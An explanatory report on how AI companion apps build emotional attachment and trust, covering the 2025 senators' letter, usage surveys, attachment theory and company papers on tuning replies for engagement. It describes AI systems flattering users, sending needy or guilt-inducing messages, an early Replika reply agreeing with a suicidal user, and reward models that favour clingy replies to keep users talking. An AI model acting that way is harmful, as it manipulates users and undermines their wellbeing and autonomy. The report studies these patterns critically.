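# How AI Companion Apps Foster Emotional Attachment: Expressive Messages, Sycophantic Replies, Generated Selfies and Voice Calls

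## What companion apps offer and what two US senators objected to

An AI companion app offers a simulated friend, partner or character for ongoing conversation. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT mainly answer questions and carry out tasks, whereas companion apps sell the conversation itself. Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, lets users design a companion and keep it. On Character.AI and Chai, users write their own characters or talk to ones that other users have written. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a survey report on US teenagers from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, defines companions as digital friends or characters "you can text or talk with whenever you want".

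In April 2025 two US senators, Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont, wrote to the makers of all three apps. They argued that the "synthetic attention" from these apps had already led users into dangerous attachment and misplaced trust. Much of the evidence on whether the apps cause these effects is newer than the letter.

### An evening with a companion

Before sending a first message, new Replika users choose a face and a personality for their companion. They can also write a backstory, which the app uses as the companion's memories. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* puts the usual fee at 10 to 20 dollars a month for more control over looks, traits and sometimes voice. Replika also charges for setting the relationship status to partner or spouse.

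A user messages a companion app that a meeting went badly. After a short pause, the companion takes the user's side, asks what the manager did next and brings up a job interview the user mentioned last week. The pause may be deliberate. According to Scientific American, some apps insert random delays because irregular rewards keep people coming back. The user complains some more, receives a picture of the companion on a sofa, and switches to a voice call while cooking. An hour after the call, the app sends a message saying that the companion has been thinking about them.

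Companion apps run on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text and that writes sentences by predicting which words typically go together, as Hwb, the Welsh Government's education site, explains in its guide to Replika. The model has no fixed character, so the app gives it a persona, a written description of who the companion is and how it talks, which the app puts in front of the conversation each time the model writes. Replika's help pages describe a mixture of the company's own models, other firms' models and scripted dialogue, so an employee may have written a seemingly spontaneous remark in advance.

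The detail about the job interview came from stored memories. A language model does not change from one chat to the next, so the app saves facts about the user and adds the relevant ones to the model's input as text. Replika does this automatically, lets users add memories by hand, and tells them that upvoting a correct recollection reinforces it. An image generator made the sofa photo from a written description. A speech system turned the user's voice into a form the model could process and turned the reply into sound. The app can also start a conversation by sending a notification, a feature Replika's App Store listing advertises as "proactive check-ins".

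Some apps also include game elements. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, described an earlier version of Replika in which the companion's mood depended on how often the user wrote and how many gifts or coins the user bought in the app and gave it.

Padilla and Welch picked out four features of these apps. The first is what they call "streams of expressive messages", text written as though the sender had feelings about the reader. Claire Boine, a law researcher who signed up to Replika to sample it, told Scientific American that about two minutes after she downloaded the app, she received the message "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" The message came too early to reflect any relationship between her and the companion.

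Their second item is sycophantic and agreeable replies. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The last part of that definition matters, since agreeing that a bad day was bad costs nobody anything. A plain case of the costly kind comes from a study of nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika, written between 2017 and 2021, by Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues. One user had asked whether it would be a good thing to kill themselves, and the app's reply agreed. (Replika was a much cruder program then, and the company has since posted that it tuned its models to respond more safely.)

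A generated selfie is a picture of a nonexistent person that the app presents as a photo the companion took of itself. Boine's message included an offer of one. Voice calls let the user speak and hear a synthetic voice answer. When the eSafety Commissioner described Replika, the paid version included both calls and the romantic relationship status. The current store listing advertises voice and video calls and invites users to share what they are seeing on video.

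### The letter and the replies

The senators sent letters dated 2 April 2025 to Character Technologies, Chai Research Corp. and Luka. *Welch, Padilla Probe AI Chatbot Apps on Safeguards for Children* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025) cites as background reports of self-harm among young users, including the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, and consumer complaints against Chai and Replika. The senators' central claim, in the copy addressed to Chai's chief executive (Office of Senator Alex Padilla, 2025), was that synthetic attention "can, and has already, led to dangerous levels of attachment and unearned trust". They traced both to "perceived social intimacy" and wrote that this trust had led users to disclose sensitive information about their mood, relationships or mental health, subjects the chatbots were "wholly unqualified to discuss".

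The senators also wrote that the average user spends about 60 to 90 minutes a day with these chatbots. They gave no source for the figure, and it seems hard to reconcile with some other data. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users of companions, only 15% reported logging on every day, 42% did so a few times a week, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Several short sessions can add up to 90 minutes. Still, 60 to 90 minutes seems more like typical use on days when someone opens an app than an average across all users and days.

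The senators asked each company four things:

- what safety measures it had introduced, when, and what tests had found about whether they worked;
- what data it trained its models on, and how the data affected users' chances of meeting age-inappropriate or sensitive themes;
- who was responsible for safety decisions, and how many safety staff it had hired and when;
- how it looked after the wellbeing of the workers who label data, enforce policy or deliberately provoke bad output in order to test the model.

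None of the four questions covers expressive messages, selfies, voice calls or how a company decides what its companion should sound like. A company could have answered them all in full without addressing the theory of harm in the letter's second paragraph.

The companies' public replies were short. Chelsea Harrison, Character.AI's head of communications, said that the company took safety "very seriously" and was in contact with both senators' offices, according to CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025). Chai and Luka did not immediately respond to CNN. In KQED's *AI Companions Can Be a Seductive Risk for Teens*, Harrison also pointed to Parental Insights, a feature that gives parents a summary of their teenager's activity, and to a separate version for teenagers meant to reduce sexual and other sensitive content. Neither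 measure deals directly with attachment. Luka and the senators agreed that Replika builds bonds but disagreed about whether those bonds are dangerous. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, had told The Verge the year before that Replika's design was meant to promote "long-term commitment, a long-term positive relationship", which might be a friendship or even a marriage.

### The chain of causes in the letter

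Spelled out, the senators' argument has five steps. A feature, such as a voice call, creates perceived intimacy, the user's sense of closeness and of being known. Intimacy then produces both attachment and unearned trust. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to a particular figure and suffers distress at losing it (psychologists apply a stricter, four-part test). Trust is unearned when it rises without a matching rise in the system's reliability or competence. For example, a user might start to believe a chatbot's medical advice because it recalled their dog's name, which is no evidence of medical knowledge. Trust leads to self-disclosure, in which the user tells the chatbot personal or sensitive things. Harm follows when the chatbot responds badly to a disclosure.

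Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. People may disclose personal things to a chatbot without feeling close to it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, covers 1,000 US adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. It found that 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% considered their chatbot a friend, so at least some of them confided in a chatbot they did not consider a friend. The reasons for using companions that Common Sense Media gave teenagers to choose from included "they don't judge me" and that companions are always available, and either would explain a confession without any bond. Disclosure is also not harmful in itself. People who tell a chatbot about their low mood may feel better for it, and the senators' case depends on how the chatbot replies.

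The letter also suggests that vulnerable users "may not realize they're chatting with AI". For adults who use companions by choice, this looks mostly wrong. When an app called Soulmate shut down in 2023, Jaime Banks, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, heard from dozens of its users. Many were grieving, and none of those she talked to believed the companion was a real person. *Interpersonalized Affordances* (2026), a paper on what people seek from AI companionship, cites earlier research showing that users confide in companions even when they understand them to be artificial. If the chain holds for such people, it doesn't depend on deceiving them about what they are talking to, and a label reading "this is an AI" would do little to break it. This may not be true of young children.

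Academics make the argument more cautiously than the senators did. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) traces what might cause traits such as the relationship's lack of a natural endpoint, and how those traits might lead to harm, but presents these links as speculative.

### How many people use companions

Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for companionship range from 4% to 35%, depending on the question. The low figure is from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In its February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 4% said they ever used chatbots for companionship, and 10% for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that the share using them for emotional support was one in five among adults under 30. The high figure is from Verasight's *Few Americans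 have used AI companion apps* (2026), a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults in which 35% had tried a companion app at least once, though only 8% called themselves frequent users. The Imagining the Digital Future Center used a broader definition, counting any social, emotional or personal use of AI, and arrived at 27% of adult internet users.

Fewer people bond with chatbots than use them. In November 2025, 6% of US adults told the same pollster that they had at some point felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. Verasight published the result as *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025), a title that understates it, since 6% of US adults is roughly 16 million people.

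The figures for teenagers vary even more. Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion, and about half used one at least a few times a month. But the leading reasons were entertainment and curiosity, and 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships, which ranged from conversation practice to romance. A quarter of the users had shared personal information. That autumn, for *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) at Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers about chatbots in general. They found that 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The surveys were only a few months apart, so most of the gap between 72% and 12% must come from how the questions were worded.

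More recent surveys show higher rates of emotional use. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 US students aged 9 to 17 and found that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely or anxious, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they used AI as a companion, Gault (2026) reported in November in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Most of those users rated the relationship as middling. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) offers the closest thing to a check on the senators' figure for time spent. It found that young people who had used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour on it,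 though this counts homework-style chatbots and companions together.

These surveys disagree partly because nobody has settled whether someone who confides in ChatGPT is using a companion. Linthicum and six co-authors (2026) argue in *AI Companions*, published in September by Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, that companionship is "a mode of use, not only a product category". On that view, the same relationships and risks can arise with any sufficiently capable chatbot. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Digital Companionship*. They surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika, interviewed 30, and found that the uses overlap. If companionship is a mode of use, the senators left out the products most people use by writing only to companion companies.

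The Stanford report lists four benefits: less loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, low-stakes practice at social skills, and support for people who have no other source of it. Linthicum and co-authors base this list on what participants said at a workshop and on other studies, one of them a Stanford survey of over 1,000 people who use Character.AI. They add that the features behind these benefits can also produce dependency, isolation and manipulation, and they treat the net effect as an open question. Anthropic co-organised the workshop behind the report, and staff from Character.AI, OpenAI and Meta took part. Readers may want to discount the list of benefits a little for that reason, but they have little reason to discount the "mode of use" claim, which extends the concern to Anthropic's own assistant, Claude.

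### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can give a reason to expect a link in the senators' chain, but it cannot show that the link exists. Company records can show what a firm measured and rewarded, and testers who pose as users can establish that an app sends a certain kind of message, but not how the message affects people. The best tool for measuring effects on people is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance so that they can attribute later differences between the groups to the conditions. In the MIT Media Lab group's randomised trial with nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, heavy use went with more loneliness, but participants chose how much they used it, so random assignment does not rule out other explanations for that finding. Surveys have the same problem. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at the JED Foundation, told NPR that its data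 cannot distinguish between AI use harming students and distressed students turning to AI. Researchers reduce the problem with regression, which relates an outcome to several factors at once. A regression coefficient is the average difference in the outcome that goes with a one-unit difference in one factor when the other measured factors stay the same. If the coefficient for daily hours of use were 0.2 on a loneliness scale, people who used an app for one more hour a day would score 0.2 points higher on average than otherwise similar people, though something nobody measured might still be the reason. Because any such estimate comes from a sample, researchers attach a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in (usually) 95 out of 100 repeated samples. Pew's margin of error for its teenage sample was 3.3 points, so its 12% for emotional support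 means roughly 9% to 15%. Users' own accounts and court cases can document one person's experience in far more detail than any survey, but they cannot establish how common it is, and a legal complaint gives only one side's version.

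## Theories of why attention from a program leads to attachment and trust

People were confiding in a computer program long before language models existed. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the early 1960s, had no voice or face and exchanged only typed sentences with its users. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained how the program worked, hoping readers would think "I could have written that" and stop being impressed.

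ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords. Each keyword had templates for splitting a sentence into parts and rules for reassembling some of them. If a user typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA found "you" and "me", discarded "It seems that", kept the words between the two keywords and added a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated any other verb in place of "hate" the same way. If it found no keyword, it produced a remark with no content or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

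Weizenbaum's best-known script made ELIZA respond like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects the patient's own words back. He chose a therapist because a therapist can plausibly know nothing. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. In Weizenbaum's account, this assumption preserves the patient's "sense of being heard and understood". Speakers then defend that impression by crediting their partner with "background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability". On this account, the user's trust is unearned because the user infers competence from a fitting reply alone.

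Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research into human-machine conversation and into how interpretation and misinterpretation work, not as a chatbot. Weizenbaum later compared ELIZA's effect to cocktail-party talk, in which people who haven't quite followed still manage to say something suitable. He considered this a necessary part of human conversation, not cheating. If he was right, gullibility explains little of how ELIZA's users responded, because they were doing what everyone does with other people.

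In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested whether people apply social rules to computers. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they entered them on that computer than on a different one, much as people are more polite to someone's face. Participants denied that they would behave this way, so the habit doesn't seem to require believing that the machine has feelings. However, the experiment measured a few minutes of politeness, which is much weaker than attachment.

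### One-sided ties and mutual disclosure

In the 1950s, Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described parasocial relationships, the lasting, one-sided bonds that audiences form with presenters and characters who don't know they exist. *Loneliness to consumption intention*, a paper on companion apps, cites later research in which lonelier audiences relied more on these bonds. It also suggests that a companion's real-time, personal replies may strengthen the sense that the bond is mutual.

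That strains the original idea. A companion with stored memories can ask how a user's job interview went, which a newsreader cannot do for a viewer. Messages therefore go in both directions, although there is still no second person whose life the relationship changes. Researchers have tested a prototype of the cartoon heroine Dora the Explorer that responded to what children said. According to the Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research*, three studies found that both Dora's responsiveness and the strength of a child's friendship with Dora helped explain how well children did on a learning task. Because these studies measured learning, they provide only indirect evidence of how responsiveness affects a bond.

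Closeness between people usually grows through mutual self-disclosure. One person says something slightly personal, the other responds kindly and shares something similarly personal, and both then reveal a little more. The psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver argued in 1988 that disclosure creates closeness only if the speaker feels understood, validated and cared for. Arthur Aron and his colleagues showed in 1997 that experimenters can start this process deliberately. Pairs of strangers who spent 45 minutes discussing increasingly personal questions felt closer afterwards than pairs who made small talk.

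In this exchange, the user of a companion app discloses real things about themselves. The companion's replies depend on what the user wrote, and a language model may pick out the painful part of a story better than a distracted friend would. But the companion's own disclosures are simulated. It may describe a lonely childhood it never had, and it risks nothing by doing so, whereas a friend who admits to a drinking problem reveals something that could hurt them.

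The theory depends on how the user feels, so it may be enough for the program to simulate its side of the exchange. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the AI emotional engagement scale* cites research in which AI systems, under certain conditions, produced closeness comparable to that of human interaction. The effect changed significantly when people thought they were talking to an AI. Users of companion apps nearly always know they are talking to one, so experiments that hide this are weaker evidence about these apps than they seem.

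Trust needs a separate explanation from attachment. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review published in September 2026, distinguishes trust, which concerns what people expect of a system or its output, from attachment, which concerns emotional closeness. A user could feel close to a companion without trusting its advice. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by the computer scientist W. Bradley Knox and colleagues, offers one possible link between the two. People find it draining to show emotions they don't have, so they tend to show something closer to what they feel, which gives others some reason to believe their warmth is sincere. Software doesn't have this limit, so users who judge it by human standards may trust it too much. This is plausible, but the example Knox and colleagues give is a science fiction film.

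### Attachment and caregiving

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the bond between infants and the people who look after them, and later researchers extended it to adults. The theory proposes that people have an innate system that makes them seek out someone protective when they are afraid or distressed. Psychologists recognise an attachment by four markers, all of which a toddler might show at a playground. The child stays within sight of a parent (proximity maintenance), runs back after a fall (using the parent as a safe haven), wanders further because the parent is there (using the parent as a secure base) and cries if the parent leaves (separation distress). The secure base most clearly separates attachment from liking someone's company, because it means the bond helps a person do things elsewhere.

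In the Harvard Business School working paper *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that companion users show all four features of attachment. For closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while working or talked to it before bed. He also cites a survey in which Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships. For the safe haven, he cites the 12% of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey who used companions for emotional or mental health support. For separation distress, he cites users who mourned after updates changed their companions.

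His evidence for the secure base is weaker, as he acknowledges. It includes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university than students without the app, and the 18% of teenagers who practised social interactions with companions. Neither shows that people went out and did more because they had a companion to return to. The evidence on closeness could also have other explanations. Many people keep their email open all day without being attached to it, though few would rate it closer than their friends.

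De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects", meaning that he expects them to elicit unusually strong attachment behaviour. He compares five kinds of target on seven features: whether the target responds, shows empathy, is available on demand, seems to have an inner life, validates people, refrains from judging them and elicits care.

- **Objects**, such as a treasured blanket, are strong only on availability.
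- **Celebrities** seem to have an inner life but cannot respond to the individual fan.
- **Pets** respond, don't judge and need looking after, but they fall short on empathy and validation.
- **Humans** can offer empathy and validation, but they aren't always available and they do judge.
- **AI companions** have all seven features to at least some degree.

These are De Freitas's own classifications of typical cases, not measurements. The result also depends on which features he chose. If he had included touch, practical help or a place in the user's wider circle of friends, humans would have come out well ahead. He also doesn't show that a target with seven of the features should attract a stronger bond than one with five. The comparison is more useful as a list of reasons why someone might bond with a companion than as evidence that the bond is stronger than bonds between humans.

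The more original part of his argument is that a companion that says it is lonely or afraid appeals to people's caregiving system, which leads them to comfort others who seem distressed. Psychologists distinguish this from the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort themselves. In an experiment that Knox and colleagues describe, participants could switch off a small humanoid robot called Nao. More of them left it on when it fearfully objected, and they often gave compassion as their reason.

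Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was a program but had stopped talking to it for about a day, troubled by how it would cope if the user could never return. The user worried that it might "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space forever". This worry is more about the companion's welfare than the user's own comfort, much like a pet owner's worry about what will happen to the pet after the owner dies.

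De Freitas argues that leaving is harder when an app engages both systems, because the user gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. He makes two predictions. First, if researchers strengthen users' attachment, for instance through personalisation or mutual disclosure, a companion's guilt appeals should hold those users longer. Second, if companions displace human contact, users' feelings of responsibility for the companion should partly explain why, even after researchers account for how much comfort the users get. The second prediction is riskier because there is a simpler explanation, which is that people who have already had company may just want less of it. De Freitas tests neither prediction in the paper.

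### From cause to harm: the needy companion

Knox and colleagues start from the product, not from the user's psychology as De Freitas does. Their causal diagrams run from common causes through a trait of the companion to basic harms, without feedback loops. Each link is a hypothesis that an experiment could test. The researchers count something as harm only if it leaves people worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one, so an app could be better than nothing and still count as harmful.

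The paper analyses four traits in detail and discusses 14 more briefly. The trait closest to the senators' "expressive messages" is high attachment anxiety, which describes the companion's behaviour, not the user's. The companion sends anxious messages, objects to time spent offline or reacts badly when the user mentions other people. In an early example from 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married because he was not with the chatbot.

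One path through the diagram begins with a company that tunes its model to keep people chatting. The model was trained on forum posts and fiction full of jealous lovers, so it can already produce possessive lines, and the tuning favours them if they keep users in the conversation. The companion starts sending sulky messages when the user goes out. The user cancels plans to avoid upsetting it, which reduces the user's autonomy and weakens friendships, and constantly reassuring the companion becomes tiring. The user is worse off than they would have been with a better-designed companion, which would have said "Enjoy your time with friends!"

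Each step seems plausible, and most are testable. The weakness is in the causes, on the left of the diagram. Knox and colleagues list eight common causes for their traits, including short product cycles and a lack of social norms for relationships with AI, and they connect all eight to attachment anxiety. A regulator therefore can't tell from the diagram which cause to tackle. One of the causes, demand from users who want a jealous companion, also makes it harder to explain the trait simply as manipulation. Character.AI, for example, has hosted a character called "possessive boyfriend".

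### What the theories predict for the four features

Most of these theories predate companion apps, so applying them to the senators' four features takes some inference. Social rules take effect within minutes, while attachment should build up over repeated episodes of distress and comfort, so a one-session experiment can show that a feature makes people feel closer but can hardly show that it makes them attached.

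For **expressive messages**, disclosure theory predicts that users will share more personal things and feel closer when a companion talks about its own feelings, provided that it does so gradually. By this theory, the "I miss you" that Claire Boine received about two minutes after downloading Replika should have little effect. The caregiving account suggests that a needy message could work even that early, by making the user feel guilty, though it would work better on users who are already attached. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary warmth and neediness independently. The caregiving account would gain support if needy messages kept people in the conversation without making them feel closer or better.

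Sycophantic replies should affect trust more clearly than attachment. Validation is one of De Freitas's seven features and part of Reis and Shaver's account, but validating a feeling differs from endorsing a belief. Knox and colleagues similarly distinguish sycophancy from "unconditional amiability", a warmth that persists even while the companion corrects the user. If closeness comes from feeling understood, a warm companion that sometimes disagrees should create nearly as much closeness as one that always agrees. Agreement should mainly raise trust in the companion's judgement, as Weizenbaum's account of the fitting reply would suggest. It might also produce a lopsided bond. A friend who approves of every plan is a comfortable haven but a poor secure base, because their approval doesn't help the user tell whether a plan is good.

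A voice call adds cues that people associate with a human being, and the replies are immediate. The social-rules research therefore predicts a stronger sense that someone is there, and attachment theory predicts more comfort during distress. Neither clearly predicts how calls affect dependence. A voice that soothes people faster could leave them needing less time with the app, or it could make the app the first thing they turn to. ELIZA's users felt understood through typed text, so voice can't be necessary for the basic effect.

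The theories offer the least guidance on **generated selfies**. A picture gives the persona a face, and an unprompted one mimics disclosure, so selfies should make the companion seem a little more real and perhaps more intimate. But appearance isn't among De Freitas's seven features, and nothing in attachment theory requires a picture. The best guess from theory is that selfies have a small effect on attachment and that most of the influence comes from the accompanying message. Sexual images may work differently, through desire, which none of these theories is meant to explain.

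### Whether the bond is attachment at all

The main objection to applying attachment theory here is that researchers have used the word "attachment" too loosely. Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist at Marmara University in Istanbul, and Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University in Hungary led a team that reviewed 12 original studies for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

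The team counted a bond as attachment only if it served all four functions, which distinguished it from companionship, parasocial ties and the tendency to attribute human feelings to a machine. They counted use as problematic only if people had lost control of it, let it crowd out other priorities or continued despite real harm. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance was not enough by itself. They also separated physical robots from software, and scripted chatbots from generative ones, because findings about one may not apply to another. They interpret people's involvement with social AI as a wide spectrum rather than a single path from warm feelings to disorder.

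One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika, of whom 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. The definitions matter here because feeling supported doesn't establish that the students turned to Replika when distressed (a safe haven), missed it when it was unavailable, or explored the world more confidently because of it.

The review also has weaknesses. It is a narrative review, so the reviewers interpreted the studies and did not pool the numbers. They had lost the detailed logs of their original database search, so they checked each included study against published records. In doing so they dropped a doctoral dissertation and a technical healthcare survey, and added a study they had overlooked, which combined app reviews with a survey of 66 users. Two of the final 12 studies were preprints, and the reviewers describe the set as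 non-exhaustive. The lost logs do little to weaken the claim that these 12 studies fail the strict test, but they do more to weaken any broader claim that no study passes it, because outsiders cannot check what the search missed.

The review also stops at 2025, and later work offers some support for the attachment view. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports a study of users who grieved when their companions received a personality update, and a systematic review from September 2026, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, gathers similar accounts. Grief is harder to explain as ordinary liking than a high satisfaction score is, but it is evidence for only one of the four markers. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* reports that researchers have also developed an AI Attachment Scale from five studies with 1,259 people. The scale measures emotional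 closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and respect or moral consideration for the AI, so someone could score highly on all three parts without having a secure base. De Freitas claims all four markers, but he draws them largely from separate studies of different people, so it is unclear how many individual users show all four.

A better reply, I'd argue on the defender's behalf, is that the senators' worry doesn't need the strict definition.

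An app that serves only as a safe haven could still lead someone to cancel plans, or to hand over secrets to a system that handles them badly. But on this argument, calling the bond "attachment" is not enough to show that it is dangerous. *A critical narrative synthesis* reserves the term "dependence" for cases with impaired control or functional harm, and notes that critiques of artificial intimacy do not show every attachment to be pathological. If the bond is looser than a child's bond with a parent, the senators need direct evidence that it harms people, and cannot infer this from what psychologists know about losing a parent or a spouse.

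## What company records show about how the replies are tuned

The causal diagram from Knox and colleagues begins with a company that tunes its model to keep people chatting. Chai Research, one of the three firms the senators wrote to, has described doing this in detail. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how the company built chatbots that "prioritize user engagement to enhance retention".

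### How Chai chooses a reply

Chai started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and trained it further on novels and other literature because standard conversational data had made its replies bland. To learn which replies people found engaging, Chai looked at what users did after receiving them, since paying people to rank tens of thousands of replies would have been slow and expensive.

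1. Chai gathered 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. For each one it recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether the user pressed the button for a different reply, and any star rating.
2. It turned this behaviour into labels. In the version that did most for retention, a reply counted as engaging if the user carried on talking and did not ask for a replacement.
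3. It trained a second, much smaller model on these labels. This reward model reads a conversation and a possible reply, and estimates the probability that the reply will be engaging in the sense of step 2.
4. During a live chat, the main model writes four candidate replies. The reward model scores them, and the app sends the one with the highest score.

The main model stays the same throughout, and the user never sees the three losing replies.

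Suppose a user writes that they might skip their sister's birthday dinner. Here are three candidate replies, with scores invented for this example:

| Candidate reply | Invented score |
|---|---|
| "A quiet night sounds nice. Sleep well!" | 0.35 |
| "She'd probably love to see you. Could you go for an hour?" | 0.58 |
| "Stay in with me! I've been dying to hear about your week." | 0.71 |

The app sends the third reply because the reward model gives it a 71% chance that the user will keep talking without requesting another version. The score doesn't account for the sister or how the user will feel tomorrow. If the second and third scores were swapped, the app would send the sensible advice instead. The method favours clingy replies only if they keep users talking, and Irvine and colleagues do not analyse what the winning replies had in common.

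### What Chai's live tests found

Chai measured the results with A/B tests, randomised trials that a company runs on its own users. The average conversation was 51% longer with a reward model trained on 12 million examples than without one. The abstract of Chai's paper gives the gain as "up to 70%", but none of the paper's tables contains a figure that high. The published text also still has the placeholder "X%" for one improvement, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

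A longer test followed new users for 30 days and compared three reward models, each trained to predict something different. Retention here means the share of new users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
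| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model. If 10 in every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, a 30% rise makes that 13. (The 10 is invented, since Chai published only relative changes.)

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. Avoiding replies that users rejected improved retention about twice as much, which suggests that part of the effect is fairly innocent and that people return because the chatbot writes fewer bad replies. The star ratings also support this explanation. A reward model that learned to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while one that learned to pick out four-star replies had no clear effect.

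Because Chai assigned users at random, these tests show that choosing replies this way caused more people to come back, but not that anyone became attached. A user might return because the stories had improved or because they had come to turn to the companion when upset, and either would raise the retention figure by the same amount. To tell these reasons apart, Chai would have had to ask users in each group whether they sought comfort from the chatbot or missed it when it was gone, and the paper reports no such questions.

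The paper is also least informative about the heaviest users. Of 531,044 conversations on one day in October 2022, half had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. Irvine and colleagues left out conversations with more than 100 messages when they measured length, because a few very long ones can distort an average. This was reasonable, but it probably excluded any user who had become dependent on a character. Conversation lengths also spiked at 70 messages, the daily limit for people who didn't pay, so a free user in an absorbing conversation would reach a point where Chai could sell them a subscription.

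Chai kept the same goals in its later work. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) picked one of three small models at random to write each reply in a conversation, with a reward model still choosing among candidates. They judged the blend by time spent and retention in groups of at least 10,000 real users. By day 20 it had beaten GPT-3.5, a far larger OpenAI model, on both measures. In a 2025 press release, Chai AI still listed longer day-30 retention among the benefits of its training methods.

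### How training on preferences can reward agreement

Many developers train on explicit comparisons instead of, or alongside, users' behaviour. A person reads two possible replies and picks the better one. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their reward model uses a standard formula for paired choices, the Bradley-Terry model:

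$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

- $x$ is everything that comes before the reply: the app's instructions, the description of the character and the conversation so far.
- $y_c$ is the reply the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a person who has read $x$ prefers $y_c$.
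- $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the score the reward model gives to reply $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores, $z$, into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is the constant 2.718.

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

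Suppose raters compare many pairs of replies that are equally good, except that one reply in each pair agrees with the user. If raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time (an invented figure), training will score that reply about 0.4 higher, since $\sigma(0.4)$ is roughly 0.6. An app that always sends the highest-scoring reply will then send the agreeing one from every such pair, even though raters preferred it only 60% of the time.

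Meta's characters also went through reinforcement learning, which changes the main model so that it writes high-scoring replies more often. This pushes the model in the same direction, though developers usually limit how far it can drift. Replies score higher for being truthful or serving the user's longer-term interests only if raters notice and prefer those qualities. For example, raters can't correct the model's response to a user's bad plan if they don't know the plan is bad and just like the friendlier reply.

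Users' thumbs-up clicks can also be misleading. Nie and colleagues found that people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained to predict these clicks would learn to associate flattery with approval, even if the user was rewarding earlier messages. Meta therefore did not use these predictions in reinforcement learning. It used them only to help select training examples, along with predictions of whether the user would write again within ten minutes.

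Chai's "ask for another reply" button could introduce a similar bias. A user who dislikes being contradicted can press it until the companion agrees, and each press marks a reply that disagreed as a failure. This is an inference from Chai's method, and Chai did not test for this bias.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

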